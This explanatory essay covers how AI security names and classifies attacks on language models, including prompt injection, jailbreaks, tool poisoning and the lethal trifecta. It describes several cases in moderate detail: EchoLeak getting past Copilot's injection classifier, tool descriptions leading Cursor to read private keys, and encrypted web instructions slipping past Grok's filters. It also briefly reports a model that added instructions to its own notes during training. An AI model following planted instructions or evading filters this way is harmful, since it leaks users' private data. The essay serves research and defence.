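# Why AI security keeps coining new attack categories, and whether its taxonomies converge

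## What gets named in AI security, and who keeps the lists

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on systems containing machine-learning models. Much of its vocabulary now concerns large language models (LLMs), which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and the products built on them, such as chatbots, email assistants and coding agents. People who find a new way to make these products misbehave usually give it a name. The security company CrowdStrike lists more than 185 named techniques for a single family of attack in its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*. Schemes for sorting the names have multiplied too. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), count more than a dozen taxonomies in the research on just two kinds of attack. They also found that none of the more than twenty public attack datasets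 they surveyed had a standardized set of categories.

### One stream of text

In an LLM application, the model's input starts with the system prompt, where the developer sets out the model's job and rules. The user's message comes next, and many applications then add outside data, such as a web page, an email, a retrieved document or the output of another program. Damianakis and Psounis write the whole input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the outside data. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process, and any token can influence what the model does next.

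The developer wants the model to follow s and u and to treat d only as content. Only words and markers inside the stream separate the three, and the model must have learned to respect them. The vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarize give the platform's system prompt full authority, the user's message a medium amount, and web pages, tool outputs and uploaded files none. Developers train models toward such rankings, but measurements show that widely used models still do not reliably separate instructions from data. So anyone who can get text into the stream has some chance of steering the model. For an assistant that reads email, that includes everyone who knows the address, whereas for a simple chatbot it is only the person typing.

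Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted text overrides the instructions an application or its user gave the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text as a user. *CWE-1427*, an entry in a catalogue of software flaws maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, gives a harmless example. A small tool takes the numbers of two catalogue entries and asks an LLM to explain the difference between them. The attacker types a number followed by a request for pirate verse about a parrot, and the tool returns the explanation with the verse attached. The developer can easily fix this tool by rejecting any input that does not have the form of an entry number, but a similar check would not work for emails, which have no fixed form.

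Indirect prompt injection places instructions in material the model reads. Suppose a recipe page contains a line in white text on a white background that tells any model summarizing the page to answer in rhyme. A user who asks for a shopping list gets a rhyming answer and doesn't see the line that caused it.

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content its safety training taught it to refuse. In the "grandma" exploit, the user asks the model to play a grandmother who recites the refused material as a bedtime story. Damianakis and Psounis point out that if the model has no system prompt, this jailbreak has no instruction to override. Talking a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks the shop's rules but no safety rule. The two categories overlap, and specialists dispute where one ends and the other begins.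 IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that people often use the terms as synonyms.

Nobody could name every attack text individually, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 texts of fifty tokens. A name therefore always covers a group of texts, and somebody has to decide what those texts have in common.

### Techniques, weaknesses, vulnerabilities, incidents

Names also refer to different kinds of things. For example, an assistant might read a person's mailbox and answer questions about it. A stranger sends an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the person later asks for a summary of the week's mail, the model reads the stranger's instructions along with everything else and follows them. It finds a confidential figure in another message and puts it in a web address on the stranger's server.

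In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an attack of this type could extract private data from its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. They called the flaw EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, the attacker needed to send only one crafted email. It got past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to catch injected prompts and a safeguard that removes links.

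An *attack technique* is a way of making a system misbehave, described from the attacker's side. The technique here is indirect prompt injection, listed as AML.T0051.001 in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of data thefts already seen in a dozen products.

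A *weakness* is a type of flaw in design, code or configuration that makes attacks possible, described from the builder's side. The assistant's builders, for example, mixed outside text into the prompt in a way that left the model unable to tell it from the developer's directives. CWE-1427 covers roughly this flaw, and MITRE lists "prompt injection" there only as an "attack-oriented term". MITRE (2009) called the difference between a weakness and a vulnerability "a deep philosophical question", but its short answer was that a weakness is a general type of developer error, whatever the context in which it occurs.

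A *vulnerability* is one instance of a weakness in a particular product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) add that someone must be able to exploit it and thereby harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. EchoLeak is the name of a vulnerability with the official number CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it without fixing the same weakness in other companies' products.

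An *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or suffered harm, whether or not an attacker was involved. There is no known malicious incident involving EchoLeak. Microsoft patched the flaw before it was publicly disclosed and had no evidence of exploitation, according to *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts* (Dissent, 2025). The record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, also lists exploitation as "none". If an attacker had used the flaw to steal data from a real mailbox, that would have been an incident. It would also be an incident if an assistant sent a salary list to the wrong colleague by mistake, with no attacker involved.

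The four kinds do not match up one to one. A single weakness can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, and a vulnerability can lead to thousands of incidents or to none. Adding up names across the four kinds therefore gives a meaningless total. A new name can also refer to something that is new in only one of these kinds. EchoLeak was a new vulnerability but, if Willison is right, it used an old technique.

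### Enumerations, taxonomies and ranked lists

An enumeration gives each item a stable identifier and doesn't need a rule for sorting items into categories. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the plainest case. *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as "a dictionary or glossary". The digits in CVE-2025-32711 give a year and no other information about the flaw. The identifier is useful because it lets several parties discuss the flaw "knowing they are referring to the same thing", in the words of the CVE Program's *Terminology*. Somebody must still decide what counts as one item. Under the CVE rules, two flaws that a supplier can fix independently should get two numbers, and doubtful cases should get one.

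A taxonomy sorts items into classes by a stated principle. The property by which it divides them is its axis. One could sort the email to the assistant by its route (indirect, through the mailbox), by its goal (data theft), by how the attacker found the wording (by hand or by automated search), or by how the text itself works on the model. Damianakis and Psounis chose the last for their own taxonomy, PIAtlas. Its six classes correspond to what the attacker manipulates:

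- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- its legibility to anyone inspecting it
- the reason to comply
- the situation or role
- the form of the response

An email formatted to look like a system message belongs under "apparent source", whatever it asks for. Earlier authors divided attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model, the stage of the operation, the type of damage, or the training failure behind the flaw. Two taxonomies that use different axes can both be sound even if they share no classes, so lists that differ don't necessarily disagree.

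Real attacks usually combine several techniques, so they don't fit neatly into a taxonomy with only one axis. MITRE has the same problem with ordinary software flaws. One arrangement of its weakness catalogue puts every entry in exactly one category, though MITRE concedes in the FAQ that weaknesses "defy strict categorization along only one characteristic". It calls the result "forced bucketing" and considers it useful for certain kinds of analysis. MITRE's *About CWE* describes the catalogue as a list with an "associated classification taxonomy", which makes it both an enumeration and a taxonomy.

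A ranked list orders a small selection of items by importance. MITRE computes its annual Top 25 of software weaknesses from the number of recorded vulnerabilities behind each weakness and their average severity. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, bases its Top 10 for LLM Applications on its contributors' judgement as well as data. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection came first in the 2026 edition despite relatively few recorded incidents. A fixed length also forces editors to merge and drop categories, so an entry may disappear because something else is more urgent, even if nobody has changed their view of what it is.

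### The list keepers

OWASP's lists come from a community of practitioners. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with the latest Top 10. It also keeps a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, in which the model acts through tools.

MITRE helps run ATLAS, CWE and CVE. ATLAS groups attack techniques under sixteen tactics, each a goal such as gaining access or stealing data. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of methods used in conventional intrusions. ATLAS draws on realistic demonstrations as well as real attacks, so it can include a technique before any criminal has used it. Each entry has a maturity label of feasible, demonstrated or realized. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsors CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration. MITRE is the secretariat for CVE, but many organisations assign the numbers, often the suppliers of the products. Microsoft,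 for example, assigned EchoLeak's number. The rules forbid these organisations to decide whether to assign a number based solely on whether a product involves AI.

NIST publishes a reference taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose latest edition is by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Security companies publish lists alongside their products, and CrowdStrike presents its list as a defence against the "#1 OWASP risk". Academics tend to propose new schemes to repair the old ones. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, proposed a scheme with its own axis, on which they placed the categories of 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label schemes.

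These groups are connected. Two of the NIST taxonomy's six authors work at Cisco, an employee of the security firm Praetorian submitted CWE-1427, and that entry cites OWASP's page on prompt injection. Two lists may therefore agree because one borrowed from the other.

### Four tests of convergence

Whether the taxonomies are converging is four separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't answer the others. Each needs evidence from at least two dates, because convergence is a change over time and a single comparison shows only how much the taxonomies differ on that date.

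**Do the schemes share words?** Evidence of convergence would be the same term appearing in more schemes' glossaries over time, with increasingly similar definitions. Damianakis and Psounis find that the lists of NIST, MITRE and OWASP have little in common beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. Shared words are the weakest of the four signs, because a word can spread while its meaning becomes less precise. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* discourages "sanitization" in the names and descriptions of weaknesses because the word has too many meanings in the industry, though the advice attached to CWE-1427 still uses it.

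To test whether two taxonomies draw the same boundaries, regardless of the names they use, a researcher can sort one set of attacks under both and check whether attacks grouped together in one are also grouped together in the other more often than chance would produce. ATLAS and PIAtlas both use the word "indirect", but since November 2025 ATLAS has also had a third type besides direct and indirect, "triggered" injection, which a user's action or a system event sets off. If the only types were direct and indirect, many triggered attacks would count as indirect.

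**Can people reliably translate one scheme into another?** The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one scheme to those of another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 items from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. It shows that such links can be drawn, but the translation would be reliable only if a second person, working independently, drew the same links and few items were left unmatched. Many of the links also connect a danger to a countermeasure, which helps compliance officers but doesn't show that two categories are equivalent. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (2026) comes closer to a test. It sorts 52 ATLAS case studies under the OWASP Top 10 and finds "substantial but uneven alignment". The unmatched material includes the steps attackers take to prepare, which the OWASP list does not cover.

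**Do they share identifiers?** This is the easiest question to check, since one can count the cross-references in the published records. The ATLAS entry for phishing includes the matching ATT&CK number, T1566, but the entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks have no ATT&CK number. Records that share an identifier refer to the same thing, but they can still classify it differently. For example, two public databases list EchoLeak under the same CVE number. GCVE lists its weakness as CWE-74, a broad class of injection flaws, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it as CWE-77, command injection. Neither uses CWE-1427, the entry that MITRE wrote for language models.

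## How particular attack names arose and spread

The term "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022, when the programmer and blogger Simon Willison proposed it for an attack that others had found. He has written about the term ever since, leaving an unusually full record of how it spread and how its meaning changed from the original. The later names have shorter histories, and most refer to special cases of the same attack.

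### Two discoverers and one name

Preamble, an AI security company, had found the problem months earlier while using OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to classify text. It emailed OpenAI about the injection flaw on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes. Preamble then kept the flaw private, as security researchers often do while a supplier looks for a fix, and published *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) on 22 September.

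By then Riley Goodside had made the problem famous by posting examples on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate an English sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed it. The attack still worked after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. He then put the text in quotation marks to mark it as data, but another user soon found a way around that too.

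The day after the first examples appeared, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that they mattered because developers were already selling software that worked the same way. He proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, a classic attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless programmer inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a ready-made SQL command. By typing the right punctuation, a visitor can end that command and add another, such as one that deletes the table of users. Developers using GPT-3 were joining visitors' text to their own instructions, which likewise let visitors add commands of their own.

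The comparison with SQL holds for the cause of the problem, but the remedy it suggested has not carried over to language models. Databases can accept the command and the visitor's data separately, which stops the attack. Willison hoped OpenAI would offer something similar, but in April 2023 he added a note that this was proving extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

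The name caught on within days. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work, and users rushed to hijack it. The next day Ars Technica used "prompt injection" in a headline about the bot, as Willison (2022) noted, and Hackaday (2022) explained the term using the same SQL comparison. The security company Adversa AI covered it on 21 September in *Towards Trusted AI Week 38* (2022). Preamble also adopted the name for its own discovery. Its researcher Jon Cefalu announced the May report in a comment on Schneier (2022), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, and said he was publishing because the issue was in the news and people had begun using the attack.

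The discovery of prompt injection and its name are mostly credited to different parties. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a guide published by the security consultancy NCC Group in December 2022, credits Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with the first public release. Preamble claims the discovery in *5 Years of Defending AI* and credits Willison with the name. Willison agrees that he named it, and in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) he called himself "a total opportunist" who had noticed that an attack under discussion had no name. However, the Economist wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that he "and others independently coined" the term, though Preamble, the likeliest rival, doesn't claim to have coined it.

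### How the meaning drifted

In 2006, the software engineer Martin Fowler described how jargon tends to grow vaguer as it spreads. Someone coins a word, often with a good definition, and then people who never saw the definition pass the word on. Fowler called this semantic diffusion and compared it to the telephone game. Popular terms are affected most because more people pass them on. Willison, who quotes Fowler's definition on his site, says he watched this happen to "prompt injection".

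He thinks people who hear a new term guess its meaning instead of looking it up. Anyone who knows SQL injection guesses "prompt injection" correctly, but everyone else assumes it means injecting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which is closer to a jailbreak. By late 2023, Meta, one of the largest AI developers, was using the term in this mistaken sense. Willison told the analyst firm RedMonk that a 27-page paper accompanying Meta's new safety tools mentioned prompt injection once and defined it as an attempt to get around content restrictions.

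Sander Schulhoff's case shows how the looser meaning got into research. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a large public competition in attacking language models, and co-wrote the paper about it. On 4 February 2024, in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024), he retracted his own definitions. He had taken prompt injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking to be the special case of tricking a chatbot into breaking its company's terms of service. A later version of the article, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), explains that he had found no clear, agreed definitions when he wrote the paper, so he used what he took to be the consensus.

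Schulhoff used to treat jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, but an argument on X changed his mind. Goodside had shown an attack that used invisible text, and a prolific jailbreaker known as Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was prompt injection. Willison and the researcher Kai Greshake then explained the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking. Schulhoff now defines prompt injection as overriding the developer's instructions with untrusted user input.

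A month later, on 5 March, Willison (2024) complained that too many people were saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In the full post, which he keeps in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), he counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. This differs slightly from Schulhoff's corrected definition. An email that redirects an assistant is not user input in the ordinary sense, so it fits Willison's condition more easily than Schulhoff's wording.

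Willison had practical reasons for separating the two terms. A successful jailbreak usually produces an embarrassing screenshot, whereas a successful injection can give a stranger the contents of a mailbox. Developers who confuse the two may conclude that the problem belongs to the model's maker and ignore it. They may also buy the wrong protection, since a filter trained on jailbreaks could catch the "grandma" story but miss an email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Some people dismissed prompt injection because they disliked "censored" models, but even someone who wants a model with no safety rules does not want it to forward password-reset emails to strangers.

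He conceded that the two overlap. Many chat products enforce some of their safety rules through a system prompt, so an attacker can sometimes jailbreak them by prompt injection. He also doubted that his correction would work. He wrote that coining a term is like releasing open-source software, because somebody has to maintain it afterwards, and that he had not maintained his well enough. By autumn 2026 he had tagged 163 posts on his site with the term.

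### The dispute over where jailbreaks belong

An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy classified jailbreaking as a type of direct prompt injection, and Willison objected that this was a misclassification. OWASP has grouped the two the same way in its Top 10.

There is a reasonable case for grouping the two attacks, since both manipulate a model through crafted input and one heading is simpler to use than two. Fogel (2025), in *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, acknowledges this "internal logic" but argues for keeping them apart. Fogel also counts MITRE's ATLAS among the schemes that combine them, although ATLAS has a separate entry for jailbreaks.

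Much of this is a disagreement about which property to classify attacks by. NIST and OWASP group attacks by the attacker's means, and by that standard jailbreaks and injections are the same kind of attack. Willison separates them by what has gone wrong. In an injection the application has mixed text from two sources, and in a jailbreak the model's safety training has failed. The useful question for a security team is whether one defence can handle both.

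Fogel argues that it can't. A jailbreak has to overcome a model's safety training, so it tends to contain role-play, odd framing or encoded text, which filters can learn to spot. An indirect injection may contain nothing suspicious. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to add the subject lines of recent messages to a reply, and the same request is dangerous only when it comes from a stranger. Fogel gives reasoning and examples but no measured detection rates, and works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. The argument is still convincing for indirect injection, but it is much weaker for direct injection, which Fogel admits can look like a jailbreak and which NIST merged with jailbreaking.

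Even Willison has sometimes used the term loosely. In June 2024 he described an "accidental indirect prompt injection attack" that had no attacker. Somebody had built a chatbot on the documentation for one of his programs, and that documentation included a sample request for the model to act as a witty gerbil. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as a gerbil. In September 2026 he wrote about "self-generated prompt injections", which OpenAI had found in a model that added strange instructions to its own notes during training.

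Willison himself stretched the term "prompt injection" when he used it for an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed instructions from the malicious website, but had run ordinary code in a folder where the attacker had planted a file. Willison agreed on 30 August 2026 and suggested another name, calling the incident "more of a confused environment attack".

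### Indirect prompt injection

Learn Prompting credits Greshake with introducing "indirect prompt injection" in 2023. The underlying fault was still the one Willison had described, in which an application joins trusted and untrusted text. The attacker's position was new, because the person typing is usually the victim of an indirect attack, whereas in Goodside's examples that person was the attacker.

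That position became valuable when products started reading outside material. Preamble recalls that the models of 2022 had no connection to outside systems, so the problem was not yet a critical threat to customers. By late 2023, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and ChatGPT could all look things up on the web. Willison told RedMonk that people were adding lines to their online biographies asking AI models to describe them as time travel experts. Bard could also read a user's documents and email, and a researcher had shown that a shared document could make it leak the user's earlier conversations. Google fixed the flaw after the researcher reported it.

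The term spread to official and commercial taxonomies. NIST gave indirect injection its own section, and CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* treats direct and indirect injection as the two basic types. Some large developers have since dropped "indirect". In October 2025, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, defined "prompt injections" as malicious instructions hidden in websites, emails or other sources. A Google paper on agent security from the same year gave much the same definition.

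The meaning of "prompt injection" has therefore shifted in two ways. Part of the public uses it for any bad prompt, while these two companies use it in their accounts only for the indirect kind. The narrower use is easier to justify, because indirect attacks are the ones that endanger the companies' customers, but it leaves out the examples for which Willison coined the term.

### Lethal trifecta

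Willison concluded from this that if people guess at what a new name means, its meaning should be impossible to guess. In June 2025 he introduced such a name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An assistant with all three can read a stranger's instructions, fetch a secret and send it out. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft. Anyone who hears the phrase can tell that there are three bad things but not which three, so Willison hoped people would search for his explanation.

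The name described no new mechanism. Willison presented it as an example of prompt injection, and his list of earlier data thefts of this type ran from April 2023 to EchoLeak. The name refers to a combination of abilities that a builder or user can avoid, rather than to an attack technique. Willison had made the same point two months earlier in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025), where he called the mixture a "toxic combination", a clear phrase that he later replaced.

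The new term spread. The Economist put "lethal trifecta" in a subtitle in September 2025, and at the end of October Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison says was partly inspired by the trifecta. Meta's rule allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that deletes files can do damage without sending anything out. Willison welcomed the addition of "change things" because his trifecta covered only data theft.

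Some writers already use these terms slightly loosely. Fogel's article lists the trifecta correctly, but its description of Meta's rule omits the ability to change things, which turns the rule back into the trifecta. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its three newest models in an outside test of Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have called the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". His phrase describes the trifecta as an attack that can be beaten, whereas Willison had defined it as a combination to avoid.

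It is hard to tell from one example whether unguessable names keep their meaning better. Such names may also spread less easily. The writer Drew Breunig, whom Willison quoted on the day of his 2024 correction, thinks buzzwords catch on because they describe "what you already intuitively know". If Breunig is right, the instant recognition that helps a name spread also encourages people to skip the definition. "Lethal trifecta" may have succeeded because it was memorable and Willison had a large readership, and it may have mattered little that people couldn't guess its meaning.

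### Tool poisoning

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, such as a program that sends email. Each tool comes with a written description, which the model uses to determine when and how to use the tool. On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs pointed out in *MCP Security Notification* that an attacker could put instructions in this description, where the model would see them but the user typically would not. Invariant called this a "Tool Poisoning Attack".

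Its researchers, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, tested the idea on Cursor, a popular coding assistant. They built a tool that appeared only to add two numbers, but its description led the assistant to read private files, including the keys used to log in to other computers, and pass them to the tool along with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the action, but the approval window did not show the stolen key. In another experiment, the adding tool did not need to run, because its description was enough to make the assistant redirect messages the user was sending with a separate, trustworthy email tool.

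Invariant called the second attack "shadowing" and used "rug pull" for a tool whose owner changes its description after the user has approved it. The announcement contained three attack names in all. The company acknowledged their links to older attacks, describing tool poisoning as "a specialized form of indirect prompt injections" and noting that attackers had already used the rug pull method with ordinary software packages.

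Willison took up "tool poisoning" eight days later with the same qualification. He also described rug pulls and shadowing, citing an article by Elena Cross. But he stressed that the underlying problem was not specific to MCP. For example, an assistant connected to somebody's WhatsApp account could receive malicious instructions in an ordinary message, without a poisoned tool. The name is useful because developers of MCP software can learn from it to show users the full tool descriptions and warn them of changes. Those measures stop rug pulls but not malicious instructions in a WhatsApp message.

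### Cryptographic context injection

In August 2026, news sites reported that Rony Utevsky, a researcher at Adversa AI, had made Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leak users' conversations and other personal information. Grok's developer had known of the flaw since June, but Grok was still leaking data when the reports appeared. Adversa called the attack "cryptographic context injection". According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the attacker leaves encrypted instructions on a web page that Grok is asked to summarize, and Grok decrypts and follows them. Safety filters that scan the page as ordinary text don't recognize the instructions.

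Most parts of the attack were familiar. The instructions arrive by indirect prompt injection, and the data leaves through a web address, as in many thefts since 2023. Disguising instructions by encoding them was also established, and CrowdStrike lists encoding among its "evasive approaches". The attack stands out because the model does the decryption itself, after the filter has run. That is a good reason to tell defenders about the attack, but it is less clear that it needs its own category.

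The same method got past the safety rules of Google's Gemini. In Willison's terms, it can therefore be used for prompt injection in one product and jailbreaking in another, and the word "injection" in its name fits only the first use. Ars Technica reported the attack, and SC Media repeated the name. A new name can easily get press coverage, as "prompt injection" did in four days, but four months is too short to tell whether other researchers will use this one.

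### Why the names keep coming

These histories can show that a cause operated in a particular case, but not how often it operates. All five names became well enough known to leave a record. Names that nobody repeated are missing, and they may well be the majority. Preamble's early research paper, for example, described its attacks as "handcrafted adversarial examples", and even Preamble switched to Willison's term. Without the failed names, nobody can say whether companies coin more durable names than independent researchers do, or whether a clever name is more likely to last.

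With that limit in mind, there are at least five explanations for the steady supply.

**New products create new routes of attack.** If this is the main cause, names should appear soon after a new type of product and refer to the part that is new. Indirect prompt injection fits this pattern well, since it followed the arrival of models that read outside material. Tool poisoning fits even better, because it could not have existed in that form before models read tool descriptions. The trifecta fits only loosely. Agents with many tools made the combination more common, but Willison's examples went back more than two years. The attack on Grok needed only a chatbot that could read web pages, and such chatbots had existed for several years.

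**Researchers earn credit for being first.** If credit drove naming, we would expect dated disclosures, arguments about priority, and discoverers who name what they find. Preamble fits the first two expectations. It published its emails to OpenAI "in the interest of establishing an accurate historical record". But the most successful name came from someone who claimed no discovery, and Goodside, who had the best claim to public credit, left the naming to him. Credit explains why people publish their findings better than why they name them.

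Companies earn attention by naming attacks, so one would expect the names to appear beside products, with claims of size and novelty. Invariant recommended its own security software in the notice that introduced tool poisoning. CrowdStrike goes further and advertises the number of techniques it has named, which gives it little reason to merge entries. It first described a collection of over 150 techniques, acquired with the company Pangea, as the industry's "most comprehensive taxonomy". In July 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions, which brought the total to more than 200, and called the collection the industry's largest. The announcement ended with a pitch for its detection product. Another version of its poster advertises more than 220 techniques.

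HiddenLayer, another security company, published its own scheme in June 2025. Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) opened *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* with a well-known cartoon about standards and introduced their work as "yet another standard". They argued that "prompt injection" had become a catch-all, and that the OWASP and MITRE lists were too general to help anyone build defences against particular prompts. They offered their scheme as subdivisions of the existing headings and asked outsiders to improve it. The scheme is more than advertising, and HiddenLayer had a decent reason for publishing it, though the company was fully aware that it was adding to the clutter.

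Commercial motives can blur the meaning of old names as well as produce new ones. Fogel says that some vendors deliberately conflate jailbreaks and injections because simpler terms make marketing easier. Vendors benefit from a broad name when describing what a product stops, and from a narrow new one when announcing their researchers' findings.

**Nobody has the authority to assign names.** Willison named prompt injection in a blog post. As one would expect without a naming authority, some attacks have acquired several names, and some names have acquired several meanings. In 2025 HiddenLayer described "refusal suppression", in which the attacker forbids the model to use the vocabulary of refusal. In 2026 CrowdStrike added "Cognitive Token Suppression", in which the attacker blocks words associated with safety, apology or policy. The two descriptions overlap heavily, and neither company had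 to check the other's list. The lack of an official registry explains such duplicates better than it explains why new names keep appearing, because a registry could have exposed the overlap but would not have reduced anyone's desire to announce something new.

The number of possible attack texts has no practical limit, so people would keep finding and naming wordings that work even if products stopped changing. Most of the new names would describe ways of phrasing or disguising an instruction. CrowdStrike described five of its 18 additions in detail, and four of those fit this pattern because they concern how the attacker words or arranges the text. The fifth, "Unwitting User Context-Data Injection", concerns a route, in which a user unknowingly saves a stranger's instructions somewhere the model will read them. Cryptographic context injection also fits the pattern, since encryption is another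 disguise. Tool poisoning and indirect injection do not, because their names refer to where the text comes in.

The last explanation is also incomplete, because an endless variety of texts makes endless names possible, but somebody still has to decide that a variation deserves one. For prompt injection, the explanations seem to apply at different levels of detail. New products best explain the few names that refer to routes, while limitless wording and companies' desire for attention best explain the long lists beneath them. CrowdStrike uses both levels, grouping its hundreds of techniques under a few broad classes for "busy teams" because the classes are "fast to teach and easy to triage".

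## What counting attack names in research papers shows

Research papers name the attacks they propose, test or cite, so they preserve many names that never became famous. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and two colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks counted the attack names in 932 papers, at least six times as many papers as comparable surveys had covered. The papers were posted on the preprint server arXiv between early 2023 and April 2026. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro read each one and listed every specific attack in it, noting whether the paper presented the attack as its own. The researchers wanted only attacks on models already in use, so they told Gemini to skip attacks that corrupt a model's training. They also told it to skip defences, metrics and umbrella terms such as "adversarial attacks".

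### From mentions to attacks

Gemini found no such attack in 69 papers. It found 6,366 mentions in the other 863, about seven per paper. Iyer and colleagues then merged mentions of the same attack, which reduced the count by 60.4%, to 2,521 groups.

That total depends on the rules for merging names, as the most cited attack in the collection, GCG, shows. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) automatically searches for a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, makes the model comply. Software first put every name in lower case, joined its words with hyphens and deleted abbreviations in brackets. This turned "Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)" into "greedy-coordinate-gradient", and merged "GCG" and "gcg", which could otherwise have counted as two attacks.

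The short name and the full name still didn't match, so a handmade list of aliases joined such pairs. The list had a little over 50 clusters, which is not many for 2,521 groups. A longer list would have lowered the total, and an obscure attack with two unrelated names probably still counts as two.

Other rules prevented merging. One stopped general terms from absorbing particular attacks, since "gradient-based" could otherwise have included GCG and all its relatives. Another kept different techniques separate when they shared a name. For example, *AttackEval* (2026) cites two separate works for AutoDAN, a name for methods that write jailbreak prompts automatically. Merging by name alone would have counted two such methods as one attack.

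The count also lists GCG separately from the "adversarial suffix", the string that GCG produces, because GCG is a way of finding attacks and the suffix is an attack. Somebody interested only in what reaches the model could leave out GCG and the other methods of generating attacks, which would remove 492 groups.

Most of the 60.4% reduction probably comes from papers citing the same well-known attacks under the same names, so it should not be read as the share of names that were duplicates. GCG appears in 376 papers under 29 different forms, and AutoDAN appears in 259 papers under 11 forms. Counted once per paper, the two attacks have 635 mentions, which merging reduced to two groups. Of the 633 mentions removed, 595 repeated a form already on the list, and only 38 were additional forms of the two names.

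All other groups were mentioned much less often. Without GCG and AutoDAN, the remaining groups average at most 2.3 mentions each, so at least a third of them must appear only once or twice. The true share is surely higher, because a few other famous attacks also account for many of the mentions. This fits the suspicion that most attack names never catch on.

The last step was to sort the groups into a tree with 507 end categories. Fewer than 5% of the groups had a name that matched a category's name exactly or closely, so Gemini placed the rest by their descriptions. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and accepted 92% of its choices. The researchers dropped 161 groups that were general terms, training attacks, measurements or otherwise out of place, which left 2,360 groups in the tree. Only 401 of the categories contain an attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106, such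 as injection through a calendar invitation, from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do.

The number of known attacks could therefore be 2,521, 2,360 or 401, depending on how finely one divides them. Iyer and colleagues think the number of categories is closer to the number of distinct attacks, and that 2,521 is a minimum for the number of names. Reviewers who work by hand get much smaller totals. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) narrowed 271 candidate studies and methods to 116 distinct jailbreaks, whereas Iyer and colleagues have 1,350 groups under jailbreaking alone. Damianakis and Psounis found similar differences among prompt injection schemes, one of which lists 29 techniques and another five.

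The size of each branch also depends on definitions. Iyer and colleagues use "prompt injection" only for indirect injection and put direct injection under jailbreaking, the reverse of NIST's earlier arrangement. Under Willison's definition, some of the 1,350 jailbreaking groups would move to prompt injection, which has 267.

### Respellings and real duplicates

Iyer and colleagues call the fragmentation of names severe, and their main evidence is the 29 forms of GCG. That figure doesn't separate respellings from independent names. Many of the forms are probably variations that a specialist would recognize at once, though a keyword search might miss them. Variants of GCG and AutoDAN also had the most chances to appear, because so many papers cite those attacks. Both counts pool papers from the whole period, so they can't show whether researchers are settling on standard names.

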